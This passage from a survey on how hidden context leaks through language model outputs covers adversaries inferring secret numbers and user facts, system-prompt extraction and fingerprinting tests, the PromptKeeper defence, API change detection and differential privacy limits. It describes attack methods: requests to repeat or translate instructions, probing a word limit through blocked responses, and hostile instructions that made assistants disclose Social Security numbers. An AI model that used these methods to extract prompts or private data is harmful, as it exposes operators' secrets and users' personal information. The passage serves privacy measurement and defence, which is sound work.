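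Practising an attack can be cheap. At August 2026 prices, the full set of practice queries for two-digit secrets cost about $7 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, $134 for Opus and $523 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more elaborate attack on Opus's four-digit secrets cost about $5,000. An adversary pays this once per model and can then use the result against anyone who uses that model. The adversary may not need to practise on the target model at all. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports success rates of up to 80% on models that process both images and text, using harmless questions and practising on a weaker model in place of the target.

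### How much the best results depend on the test

Each headline figure is the best result for a given model and secret length across 18 requests, several types of adversary and different numbers of responses. Choosing the best result after scoring inflates the figure. With 100 scored secrets and a 10% chance of guessing a digit, the best of 18 useless requests would typically score about 16%. This inflation is too small to explain a score of 82% or 100%, but it matters for weak results, such as the 19% for the first digit of GPT-5.4 nano's eight-digit secrets.

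There are only 100 two-digit numbers, so every number in the scored set had also appeared in training. That is fair for an attack on a two-digit secret, since a real adversary could practise on all 100, but it doesn't show that the adversary had learned a general rule. In another test, Fairoze and colleagues held back ten two-digit numbers during training, and the adversary got 43% of the digits right for Opus and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers did not pick the best setting for each model in that test, so the drop from 100% has more than one cause. For the four-digit secrets, they kept the scored numbers out of training, so the 82% result doesn't come from numbers the adversary had already seen.

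The text around the secret also affects how often it is recovered. When the context contained other four-digit numbers, a simpler adversary recovered the secret only 1.4% of the time from Opus and 2.3% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are still more than 100 times chance, but far below 82%. In the hardest test with two-digit secrets, the secret was one line in a memory file, amid a biography full of other numbers. Recovery fell to 2.9% for Opus and 1.1% for GPT-5.4, where chance is 1%, but stayed at 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

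Responses to requests for creative paragraphs, recipes or quizzes revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets, but a separate test with one-digit secrets and 178 real user requests found more leakage. Fairoze and colleagues deleted every digit from the responses and trained adversaries on what remained. One adversary, which used a numerical summary of each response's meaning, identified Opus's secret digit 61% of the time. Another, which used only the response's length, identified GPT-5.4's 41% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the secrets in the training data, every adversary's accuracy fell to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing. The secret therefore affects more than the model's choice of numbers, although this test has only 80 scored cases and its ten possible secrets all appeared in training.

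### Suppression as a cause of leakage

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the effort to protect a number is what reveals it. They measure suppression by comparing how often a model writes its secret with how often it would do so by chance:

suppression = 1 − (rate at which the model writes the secret) / (chance rate)

A model scores 1 if it never writes the secret and 0 if it writes it as often as chance would predict. Opus scored 0.63, so it wrote its secret a little over a third as often as chance would predict.

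Models that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models (1 would mean that both measures rank the models identically). Most of this correlation comes from the gap between models that leak a lot and models that barely leak. Among the three leakiest models the correlation was 0.50, which means little with three data points. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secret slightly more than Opus did, at 0.69, but leaked less.

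A correlation across eight models could have many explanations, so two further tests are stronger evidence. In the first, the context contained several numbers of the same length, but only one was secret. For the four models that leaked in this test, the adversary recovered the secret far more often than chance in the simpler contexts, but never recovered the other numbers noticeably more often than chance. The leak therefore depends on the instruction to protect a number, not just on the number's presence in the context.

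The second test changed the wording of the instruction. The table shows the percentage of digits the adversary got right for two-digit secrets, where chance is about 10%.

| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | One short line | Note in a memory file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% | 66% |
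| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30% | 23% | 24% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

For Opus and GPT-5.4, a more forceful instruction made the number easier to recover. The adversary had trained only on responses to the standard instruction, so some of its drop under the milder wordings could come from unfamiliar responses. Unfamiliarity can't explain why it did better under the long policy, which was also new to it. The test used only ten secret numbers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

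The scores below 10% are more likely to come from how the researchers split the data than from a leak that the adversary consistently misinterpreted, though such scores would normally suggest a leak. If the ten test numbers contain many 7s, the training numbers contain fewer, so an adversary with no real information will guess 7 too rarely.

Experiments on models' internal calculations suggest why it is hard for a model to avoid a concept without leaving traces of it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told models to avoid a concept and then looked for it in those calculations. In Llama 3.1 8B, simple classifiers detected the concept more strongly than when the prompt had not raised it. The model's text was also closer in meaning to the concept, even though it never used the word. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't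 Think of the White Bear*, found that telling a model not to mention something can make it more likely to do so, especially after a long stretch of other text.

### Facts about a user

Fairoze and colleagues' memory test is closer to the email assistant example. They gave Opus a random selection from 15 facts about one user and asked it to do routine writing tasks. For each fact, the adversary had to guess from the text whether Opus had been given it. A trained adversary had an advantage of 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that only looked for explicit mentions of the fact.

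The gap is smaller when few false alarms are allowed. The trained adversary detected 64% of the facts that Opus had seen, but it gave false alarms for 32% of the facts that Opus hadn't. The model that looked for explicit mentions had a false positive rate of 2.4%. At that rate, the trained adversary detected 14.0% of the facts and the other model detected 8.2%.

In one example, Opus wrote an email to explain changes in the user's productivity. The trained adversary correctly guessed that the context mentioned two books about adoption, which the email doesn't mention. One correct guess proves little when the adversary is wrong about a third of the facts that are absent, so the average is better evidence.

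That average may include legitimate uses of the facts. The same email said that the user had taken four days off work to attend court, which is relevant to productivity. A relevant fact should change the answer, so an adversary that detects the change hasn't found a privacy problem. A stricter test would count only facts that are irrelevant to the task. The experiment also covers only one user profile and one model, so it can't show how much the advantage varies between people.

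In a separate experiment, hostile instructions also led assistants based on Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro to disclose Social Security numbers.

### Why GPT-5.4 looks resistant in one study

None of the adversaries in *Can You Keep a Secret?* did well on the stories GPT-5.4 wrote under the milder instruction. GPT-5.4 itself was right 41.9% of the time, Opus 43.3% and DeepSeek 50.0%. Yet Fairoze and colleagues recovered 99.5% of the digits in its two-digit secrets and 63% of those in its four-digit secrets.

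The most likely reason is that the first study's adversaries looked for a story that resembled the word, while the second study's adversaries could learn any pattern. GPT-5.4's stories may lean toward some words and away from others. When it read its own stories, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the word. These opposite results average out to near 50% over all 15 words, which looks like no leak. A trained adversary could learn which words GPT-5.4 avoids and reverse its guesses for those. Some of the variation between words is probably luck, because there was only one story per word.

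The task also matters, because a list of random numbers exposes avoidance more directly than a story does. The adversary in the second study could also combine up to ten responses, while the adversary in the first had only one story. GPT-5.4's creative paragraphs revealed almost nothing in the second study either, when the secret was a two-digit number. But when the secret was a single digit, a trained adversary could exploit even the length of GPT-5.4's answers to ordinary requests, so the adversary's training probably accounts for much of the difference. Training an adversary on GPT-5.4's stories about secret words would settle the question, but neither study did this.

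### When secrecy instructions help

The two studies' results seem to support opposite advice about secrecy instructions. When the prompt gave a secret word without asking for secrecy, the adversary was right 97% to 100% of the time for Llama 4, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. Asking for secrecy lowered the adversary's accuracy by 20 to 27 percentage points for the first three and from 99% to 42% for GPT-5.4, but made no difference for Opus, where it was 78% either way. With secret numbers, however, the mildest instructions were the safest for most models.

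Both results make sense if a secret can make the model write about it either more or less than it otherwise would. A word such as "violin" suggests music, concerts and wood, so the story tends to include them unless something prevents it. A random number has few associations, so without a secrecy instruction the model would probably write it about as often as any other number. A secrecy instruction weakens the effect of these associations but also makes the model avoid the secret. This often reduces the leak for words, unless the avoidance becomes the stronger effect. Since numbers have few associations to begin with, the instruction mostly makes the model avoid the number, which leaks information about it.

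Secrets in a user's profile are usually more like words than numbers. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) measured "semantic leakage", their name for the tendency of words in a prompt to draw a model's output toward related meanings, in 13 models. In the title's example, a model told that a man likes yellow says he drives a school bus. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, found that a detail about one person can also affect answers about another. After reading that Henry likes koalas, models gave answers about Michael's favourite food that were closer in meaning to koalas.

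In another of their tests, the context described someone walking past a place such as a cosmetics store, and the model had to guess the person's gender. When the context contained a stereotypically female detail, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. An adversary who guesses that such a detail was present whenever the model answers "female" would have an advantage of about 0.21 from a single answer. None of the prompts asked for secrecy, so leaving out the secrecy instruction doesn't make ordinary personal details safe.

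### Whether more capable models leak more

Both groups conclude that more capable models leak more. Holtzman and West found no leak in Llama models with 3 billion or 8 billion weights, but the adversary was right 84% of the time for a Llama model with 70 billion. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the adversary's accuracy was 59% with 4 billion weights and 83% to 84% with 12 billion and 27 billion.

However, the adversary in that study was normally the same model as the writer. If the small models also read their own stories, poor reading could explain their scores just as well as good secrecy could. Other measurements suggest that small models do leak. Chen and colleagues found semantic leakage in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Ramnauth and Scassellati found it in Llama 3.1 8B even when they told the model in the prompt to avoid the concept. Both teams compared the meaning of the output with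 the concept, so they didn't need a small model to guess it.

Among small models, size has no consistent effect. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested four Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The smallest generally leaked the least, but the 3-billion model often leaked more than the largest. The smallest model tended to write the same thing whatever came before. For example, it wrote that a woman saw a tree in the yard whether the house was described as charcoal black or emerald green. That output reveals nothing about the color, but only because the model didn't use the context. By contrast, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, found that larger models within a family leaked less emotional tone, such as when a sentence about lost keys made an unrelated continuation gloomier.

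The evidence from Fairoze and colleagues is also mixed. Under the standard instruction in the wording test, Opus leaked more than Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro more than Flash-Lite, and GPT-5.4 more than GPT-5.4 nano. But with one-digit secrets and real user requests, the best adversary was right 86% of the time for Flash-Lite and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also report that models with higher scores on a public leaderboard produced less varied digits, but that correlation is based on eight models and is not statistically significant if either Opus or Flash-Lite is left out.

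The experiments also covered one open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, at successive stages of its training. The secret, a two-digit number, holds 6.64 bits of information. With the base model, which had learned only to predict text, the adversary's remaining uncertainty was 2.91 bits. It fell to 1.37 bits after the model had trained on example answers, human preferences and problems with checkable solutions. Later training increased the leak, but more than half of the information was already available from the base model. The base model might have leaked by repeating the secret instead of avoiding it, so the leak may not have the same explanation at every stage.

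Neither experiment appears to have a published replication on newer models, and nobody can repeat the Grok results because xAI retired both models in May 2026. However, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports a possibly related effect in one newer model, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.6-Pro, whose behaviour could help an adversary extract a secret from its system prompt.

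## Tests on deployed services and their system prompts

In the experiments with secret words and numbers, the researchers wrote both contexts and chose which one the model received. A user of a commercial service can't do this, because the operator wrote the system prompt and the user can't get responses without it. The user can instead set up a copy of the service with a suspected prompt and check whether the two respond alike. Operators can play the full game on their own services, and users can play it with the part of the context they control, such as their name.

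### Comparing a service with a copy

Suppose a company suspects that a rival's email assistant uses the company's own system prompt. It gives the prompt to a copy of the model behind the assistant and sends the same questions to the copy and to the rival's service. It then uses a two-sample test to check whether the two sets of responses differ by more than chance would explain.

One common version is the permutation test. The company measures the difference between the two sets of responses, then pools them and measures the difference again for thousands of random splits into two new sets. If the two systems respond in the same way, the labels "service" and "copy" are interchangeable, so the real difference should be similar to those from the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits that differ at least as much as the real sets do.

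For example, suppose 60 of 100 replies from the service open with a formal greeting, compared with 50 of 100 from the copy. About 20% of random splits of the 200 replies into two groups of 100 show a gap at least that large, so this is weak evidence of a difference. With the same proportions in 400 replies each (240 and 200), only about 0.6% of random splits do.

Counting greetings works only if the difference is in the greetings. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole responses by counting the positions at which two responses have the same token. They then calculate

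distance = (average agreement between two service responses) + (average agreement between two copy responses) − 2 · (average agreement between a service response and a copy response)

If the service greets formally 60% of the time and the copy 50%, two greetings from the service agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Two greetings from the copy agree 50% of the time, and so do one from the service and one from the copy. The greeting therefore contributes 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.02.

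Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered, for example by rounding the weights or adding a watermark. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses to each, the test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time, at a false positive rate of 5%. In a game where the hidden bit decides whether the service runs the original model or the altered one, these rates give an advantage of about 0.72. The distance is computed separately at each position, so it can miss differences in how parts of a response go together. If one assistant always pairs a formal greeting with a formal sign-off and another mixes formal and informal ones freely, the distance can be zero even though the assistants are easy to tell apart.

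### Testing for a particular system prompt

Levin and colleagues (2025) designed a permutation test for system prompts in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?*. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing models for ideological bias, describes how the test works:

1. The tester sends each of n questions k times to the service and k times to a model with the reference prompt.
2. A separate model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
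3. The tester averages the embeddings in each set and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
4. The tester shuffles the responses to each question between the two sets and recalculates the similarity many times. If the real similarity is lower than almost all the shuffled ones, the prompts probably differ.

A permutation test is valid with any summary of the responses, but *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) points out that it can detect only differences that appear in that summary. For example, an assistant that is very formal half the time and very casual the other half may have nearly the same average embedding as one that is always neutral, so a test that compares average embeddings could miss the difference.

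The test is also better at showing that a rival does not use the company's prompt than at showing that it does. A low p-value is evidence that the prompts differ, but a high one may mean that they match or that the company collected too few responses to detect a difference. To support an accusation, the company needs to show that the test would have detected a different prompt written for the same job.

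Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) address this in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* by testing whether a suspect service resembles the owner's more closely than an unrelated baseline does. Across 288,000 responses, the system prompt accounted for 24.4% of the variation in output. When the suspect service ran on the same model as the owner's, the AUC was 0.876, so a copied prompt usually scored higher than an unrelated one. When the models differed, the average AUC fell to 0.725.

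The method worked well on paraphrased prompts, but a thief who knew about it could avoid detection more effectively. On a task with short, structured answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone reduced the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

*PromptCOS* (2025) describes a watermark that a system prompt's owner adds before anyone can copy the prompt. To test whether a suspect service uses a copy, the owner sends it a special query and checks whether the response is similar enough to what the watermark should produce.

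### Differences that have nothing to do with the prompt

When a two-sample test finds a difference, the system prompt is only one possible cause. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A company that compared such a service with its own copy of the original model would find a large difference even if both used the same system prompt.

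The test can also react to trivial changes. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that a system message consisting of a single space, with no other change, altered the verdict of Gao and colleagues' test for three of five open models. In a separate check of 75 services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 44% departed from the model's official template for formatting messages, and some inserted hidden system prompts.

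Different sampling settings can similarly make the test detect a difference when the prompts are identical. If a prompt produces a formal greeting 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it does so about 64% of the time at 0.7, and the test will detect this difference with enough replies. Gao and colleagues had the same problem with numerical precision, because providers can reasonably run a model at more than one. They compared each service with two reference versions and flagged it only if it differed from both. A tester who doesn't know the temperature could do the same with copies at several temperatures, but would miss more real differences. If the provider shares the seed used for random sampling, the tester can compare individual responses instead of distributions. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this approach with two-sample tests.

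The service may also change during the test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the answer. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, a service has about a 3% chance of changing during a two-week test. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

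*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need token probabilities, which most services don't return. It uses inputs for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At a temperature of zero, the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, because of small variations in the calculation. Even a slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the service stops returning one of the tokens. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

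Neither method can tell a new system prompt from a new model or new hardware. Prompts do sometimes change. In three incidents in 2025, altered system prompts reached users of Grok on the social network X. A tester can reduce the risk by querying the service and the copy over the same period, and by checking whether the service's early responses differ from its late ones. These precautions don't help against a provider trying to evade detection. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers providers that substitute another model only some of the time.

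All these problems arise because the tester can't choose the hidden bit at random for each conversation. A two-sample test can therefore show that two systems differ, but not how much the responses reveal about a particular line in the system prompt.

### Measuring the advantage from the operator's side

An operator can switch a service's system prompt. In *Automating Prompt Leakage Attacks on Large Language Models Using Agentic Approach*, Sternak, Runje and colleagues (2025) use two versions of a prompt to define when it is secure. The adversary knows both the original prompt and a "sanitized" version without the secret, talks to a chatbot that has one of them, and guesses which. Its advantage is, as before, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, with "original" as the positive answer. The prompt is secure if this advantage stays below a threshold the operator chooses, however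 much effort the adversary makes.

Sternak and colleagues recommend replacing the secret with a plausible fake in the sanitized prompt. If the prompt just left the secret out, the adversary could win by noticing that the chatbot does its job differently. In their experiment with a chatbot for a fictional car company, the original prompt allowed special discounts in Europe and Croatia, and the sanitized prompt moved these discounts to the USA and Texas.

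The paper measured the adversary's advantage rather than only searching the responses for leaked text. GPT-4o-mini played both the chatbot and the adversary, with 40 conversations under each prompt. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the intervals below use the usual formula for 80 independent games.

| Protection | Advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.82 |
| Protective instructions in the prompt | 0.225 | 0.01 to 0.44 |
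| Protective instructions and a second model that filters responses | 0.10 | −0.12 to 0.32 |

The unprotected chatbot clearly leaked, and the protections clearly helped. But 80 games are too few to show that the filter improved on the instructions alone, or that the filtered chatbot was safe.

The adversary could also answer "don't know", which makes its measured advantage harder to interpret. Suppose it recognizes the sanitized prompt half the time and answers "don't know" otherwise. It never answers "original", so its advantage under this scoring is zero. If it had to guess, it could answer "original" whenever it was unsure, and its advantage would be 0.5. The measured values are therefore lower bounds even for this adversary.

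### PromptKeeper

PromptKeeper (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) is a defence that uses a hypothesis test to check each response for signs of the system prompt before the user sees it. The operator scores each response by how probable it is given the secret prompt, averaged over its tokens. The operator then compares this score with two sets of scores collected in advance, one from responses generated with the prompt and one from responses generated without it. If the score fits the second set much better, PromptKeeper passes the response as safe.

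Visibly refusing to give an unsafe response also reveals information. In Jiang and colleagues' example, the system prompt limits email drafts to 100 words. The adversary asks the assistant to repeat the sentence "I draft at most 50 words", then tries other numbers. The assistant repeats the wrong ones, but when the number is close to 100, the check detects a leak and blocks the response, which reveals the limit.

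PromptKeeper instead generates a new response using a dummy prompt, which is about as long as the real one but contains only generic instructions. In the example, the assistant then repeats the sentence whatever the number is, so the adversary learns nothing.

This disguise works because any model would repeat the sentence in much the same way. If the real prompt gives the assistant a distinctive style, such as always signing off with the company's name, the adversary could ask for the sentence followed by a normal sign-off. A missing company name would then reveal as much as a refusal, because it would show that PromptKeeper had switched prompts. Jiang and colleagues don't report testing this attack.

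They tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on 79 real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store. In one attack, the adversary made hostile requests, such as asking the model to repeat or translate its instructions. In the other, the adversary asked ordinary questions and used a trained model to reconstruct the prompt from the answers. The table gives token F1 scores from 0 to 100, which measure how much the recovered text overlapped with the real prompt and penalize both missing and extra words.

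| Defence | Hostile requests, Llama | Hostile requests, Mistral | Ordinary questions, Llama | Ordinary questions, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 59.2 | 33.6 | 37.2 |
| Instruction not to reveal the prompt | 55.6 | 56.6 | 31.5 | 34.3 |
| PromptKeeper | 13.2 | 16.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| No system prompt to reveal | 12.6 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 21.5 |

The last row is the baseline. An adversary scores above zero even when there is no secret, because system prompts share many common words. Against hostile requests, PromptKeeper reduced the overlap almost to this baseline. Against ordinary questions, it closed 78% of the gap to the baseline for Llama and 60% for Mistral.

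Other measures of similarity have even higher baselines. With ordinary questions to Llama, the cosine similarity between the real and reconstructed prompts was 90.9 out of 100 with no defence, but it was still 83.0 when the model had no system prompt. A reconstruction can also score highly without matching the exact text. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* reports that the same reconstruction method scored 91.4 on 500 system prompts but reproduced none of them exactly.

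None of these scores measures advantage in the guessing game. A reconstruction could have little overlap with the real prompt and still reveal the one fact that the operator needs to hide, such as which customers get a discount. To measure how much the outputs reveal about that fact, the operator would have to play the game with two versions of it.

It is also unclear how often PromptKeeper replaces harmless responses. Jiang and colleagues let it miss 5% of leaking responses, but they model leaking responses on all responses generated with the system prompt, whether or not they leak it. Taken literally, this means PromptKeeper would replace about 95% of ordinary answers. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that the protected models still followed their system prompts well, so the working version may set its threshold differently.

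### Changing the user's name

Deployed services can have hidden inputs besides the system prompt. For example, ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether people with different names get different answers by generating answers to the same real requests with different names in the context.

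Their main measure is close to the guessing game. GPT-4o saw two answers to the same request, one generated for a female-sounding name and one for a male-sounding name, without being told which was which. It could match the answers to the two groups if the pairing would reflect a harmful stereotype, or say there was no such stereotype. The researchers subtracted the rate of reversed matches from the rate of correct matches, because random variation produces both equally often.

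This difference equals the advantage of an adversary that uses GPT-4o's matches and guesses at random when there are none. If f is the rate of correct matches and r is the rate of reversed ones, the adversary is right with probability f + (1 − f − r)/2. Its advantage is twice this probability minus one, which equals f − r.

The researchers had to hide the names from GPT-4o. When they first labeled each answer with its group, GPT-4o classified almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the labels.

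For a random sample of requests, the score was below 0.1% for every model, which is an advantage of less than 0.001. It was highest for requests to write a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above 2%. But an adversary that looks only for harmful stereotypes misses other differences. When GPT-4o judged which of two answers from GPT-4o-mini used simpler language, it chose the one for the female-sounding name 52.1% of the time, counting ties as half. This is an advantage of 0.042, more than forty times the 0.001 bound for stereotypes in the random sample. Human raters agreed only moderately with GPT-4o's judgments, so many users might not notice the difference, but an adversary can still use it to help guess the name.

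The result also depends on how the name reaches the model. Stereotype scores were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's custom instructions. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found a stronger effect when identity information was in the user's message than in the system prompt. It also found significant differences for non-binary users in several tasks, but not when a name was the only clue, possibly because names rarely indicate that someone is non-binary. A low advantage in a name-swapping test may therefore mean only that the name was a poor signal of the attribute.

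*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports much larger effects. Llama 3 and Qwen3 often gave different answers to Black and white users and to women and men, in some applications on more than half the questions. These percentages don't measure advantage, because a model can change its answers often without revealing who asked, if the changes follow no consistent pattern.

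Researchers can also test the context that services have built up about real users. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) describes a survey in which ChatGPT and Gemini users paste 13 set questions into their own accounts. This captures stored memories and settings that an artificial profile would lack. But the users differ in many ways, so the researchers can't tell which part of the context caused a difference in the answers.

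## Limiting the advantage by differential privacy

Secrecy instructions and filters such as PromptKeeper make known attacks less successful, but a better adversary may still succeed. Differential privacy limits the advantage of every adversary, including those nobody has thought of. This guarantee requires the operator to change how the system produces its answers, usually by restricting how far the secret can shift the model's probabilities.

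### The definition

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced differential privacy for statistical databases under the name "ε-indistinguishability". Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A process is ε-indistinguishable if no output is more than e^ε times as likely with one database as with a neighbouring one. At ε = 0.1, for example, no output is more than about 11% more likely with one than with the other.

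Researchers now call this differential privacy and usually allow for a small chance of failure, δ. A process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring inputs c and c′ and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(c) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(c′) ∈ S] + δ

With δ = 0, this is the 2006 definition. For a language model, M is the whole procedure that turns a context into an answer, and neighbouring contexts might differ in one document, one worked example or one group of sensitive words.

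In the email assistant example, a formal greeting is 1.2 times as likely with the bankruptcy as without it (60% against 50%), and an informal one is 1.25 times as likely without it (50% against 40%). The greeting therefore satisfies the definition with ε = ln 1.25, or about 0.22. The telltale phrase appears in 10% of replies with the bankruptcy and never without it. It gives the same advantage from one reply as the greeting does, but it satisfies the definition only if δ is at least 0.1, however large ε is.

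Dwork and colleagues chose a limit on ratios because total variation distance does not capture this difference. They imagine a database of n people that answers every request by publishing one random person's record. Changing one record moves the distribution of answers by a total variation distance of only 1/n, yet every answer exposes somebody. This process satisfies the modern definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so a guarantee with δ that large offers little protection. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) note in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* that researchers typically choose a δ below 1/n.

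### The limit on advantage

Suppose an adversary plays the two-context game with neighbouring contexts. We can apply the definition to the outputs for which it answers 1, and then, with the contexts swapped, to the outputs for which it answers 0. Writing TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates, this gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

Since the advantage is TPR − FPR, adding the two lines and rearranging gives

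advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

Humphries and colleagues proved this limit for membership inference. An earlier limit, from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), was e^ε − 1. At ε = 1 this is 1.72, which is uninformative because the advantage can't exceed 1. A later improvement lowered the limit at ε = 1 to 0.63, and the formula above lowers it to 0.46.

With δ = 0, the limit on the adversary's advantage cannot be lowered. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022) shows that for every ε, some differentially private process allows an adversary to reach the limit. A simple example is a program that answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and incorrectly otherwise. At ε = 1, the program is correct 73% of the time, and an adversary that guesses according to its answer has an advantage of 0.46.

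| ε (with δ = 0) | Largest possible advantage | Highest possible rate of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 0.905 | 95.3% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 0.9993 | 99.97% |

These limits hold regardless of the adversary's computing power or what else it knows. They restrict only how much the answers depend on a person's own record, so they are consistent with Dwork's proof that a useful database can always help someone learn something new about that person.

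The table also shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as ε grows. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, describe an ε of about 4 as a common choice for training models, although that value can't rule out membership inference. They point out that attacks still fail in many practical situations with an ε this large. The proofs have to cover extremely powerful adversaries, such as one that can see and tamper with the intermediate steps of training.

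### Why ε is a constant

Unlike a longer key in cryptography, a smaller ε makes the answers worse for everybody.

Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a database that reports how many of its n people have some condition. To get ε-indistinguishability, the database adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the count is typically off by about 10, which hardly matters in a survey of 10,000 people, but at ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ it would be off by about a trillion.

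Changing the kind of noise does not avoid the problem. An ε far below 1/n would make the answers nearly the same for every database, by the same hybrid argument that rules out a negligible advantage for a useful language model. Dwork and colleagues therefore describe ε as "a parameter chosen by policy".

### How ε adds up

If the ratio of probabilities is limited to e^ε for each output, it can be as large as e^(2ε) for two outputs together, because the ratios multiply. For k outputs with δ = 0, the limit is e^(kε), even if the adversary chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Researchers therefore treat ε as a privacy budget, and each output uses up part of it.

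A language model can use up this budget quickly, because every token it outputs may depend on the secret. If each token has an ε of 0.01, a 500-token reply has a total ε of 5, which allows an advantage of up to 0.99.

Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026), in *Private PoEtry*, use a more economical rule, which accepts a small δ in return for a smaller total:

total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k · log(1/δ))

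With δ = 10⁻⁵, the same 500 tokens now have a total of 1.12, which limits the advantage to 0.51. The total is lower because some tokens will be evidence for the secret and others against it, so the worst case on every token at once is very unlikely. The total still grows with more tokens, and after ten such replies it is 3.9, which limits the advantage to 0.96.

These totals can greatly overstate how much a particular system leaks. Under the simple rule, ten greetings from the email assistant have a total ε of 2.2, which allows an advantage of up to 0.81. The best adversary achieves 0.26.

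Processing a private output doesn't use any more of the privacy budget, provided that the processing doesn't use the secret again. An operator can therefore use part of the budget once to produce a private text, then reuse the text. Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models*, use a private method to generate artificial examples that resemble confidential ones. The model can then use the artificial examples to answer any number of questions without using more of the budget.

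### DP-Fusion

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FUSION*, apply differential privacy to a single document. Suppose a hospital wants a model to rewrite a doctor's notes so that readers get the medical content but can't work out the patient's name or the dates of treatment. A labelling program first marks the sensitive tokens and sorts them into groups, such as names and dates. DP-Fusion then writes the new version one token at a time:

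1. The model calculates probabilities for the next token from a redacted document, in which placeholders replace all the sensitive tokens. The number of placeholders matches the number of missing tokens, so both versions have the same length.
2. For each group, the model repeats the calculation with that group restored and the others still redacted.
3. For each group, the software mixes the two sets of probabilities, giving a weight of λ to the ones from step 2 and 1 − λ to the ones from step 1. It picks the largest λ, up to 1, that keeps the mixture within a fixed distance of the redacted version.
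4. The software averages the mixtures, draws a token and adds it to the text. The process then starts again for the next token.

The distance in step 3 is the Rényi divergence of order 2. For distributions P and Q over the next token y, it is

D₂(P, Q) = log Σ P(y)² / Q(y)

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so the software calculates it both ways and uses the larger result. A larger λ never reduces the divergence, so the software can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

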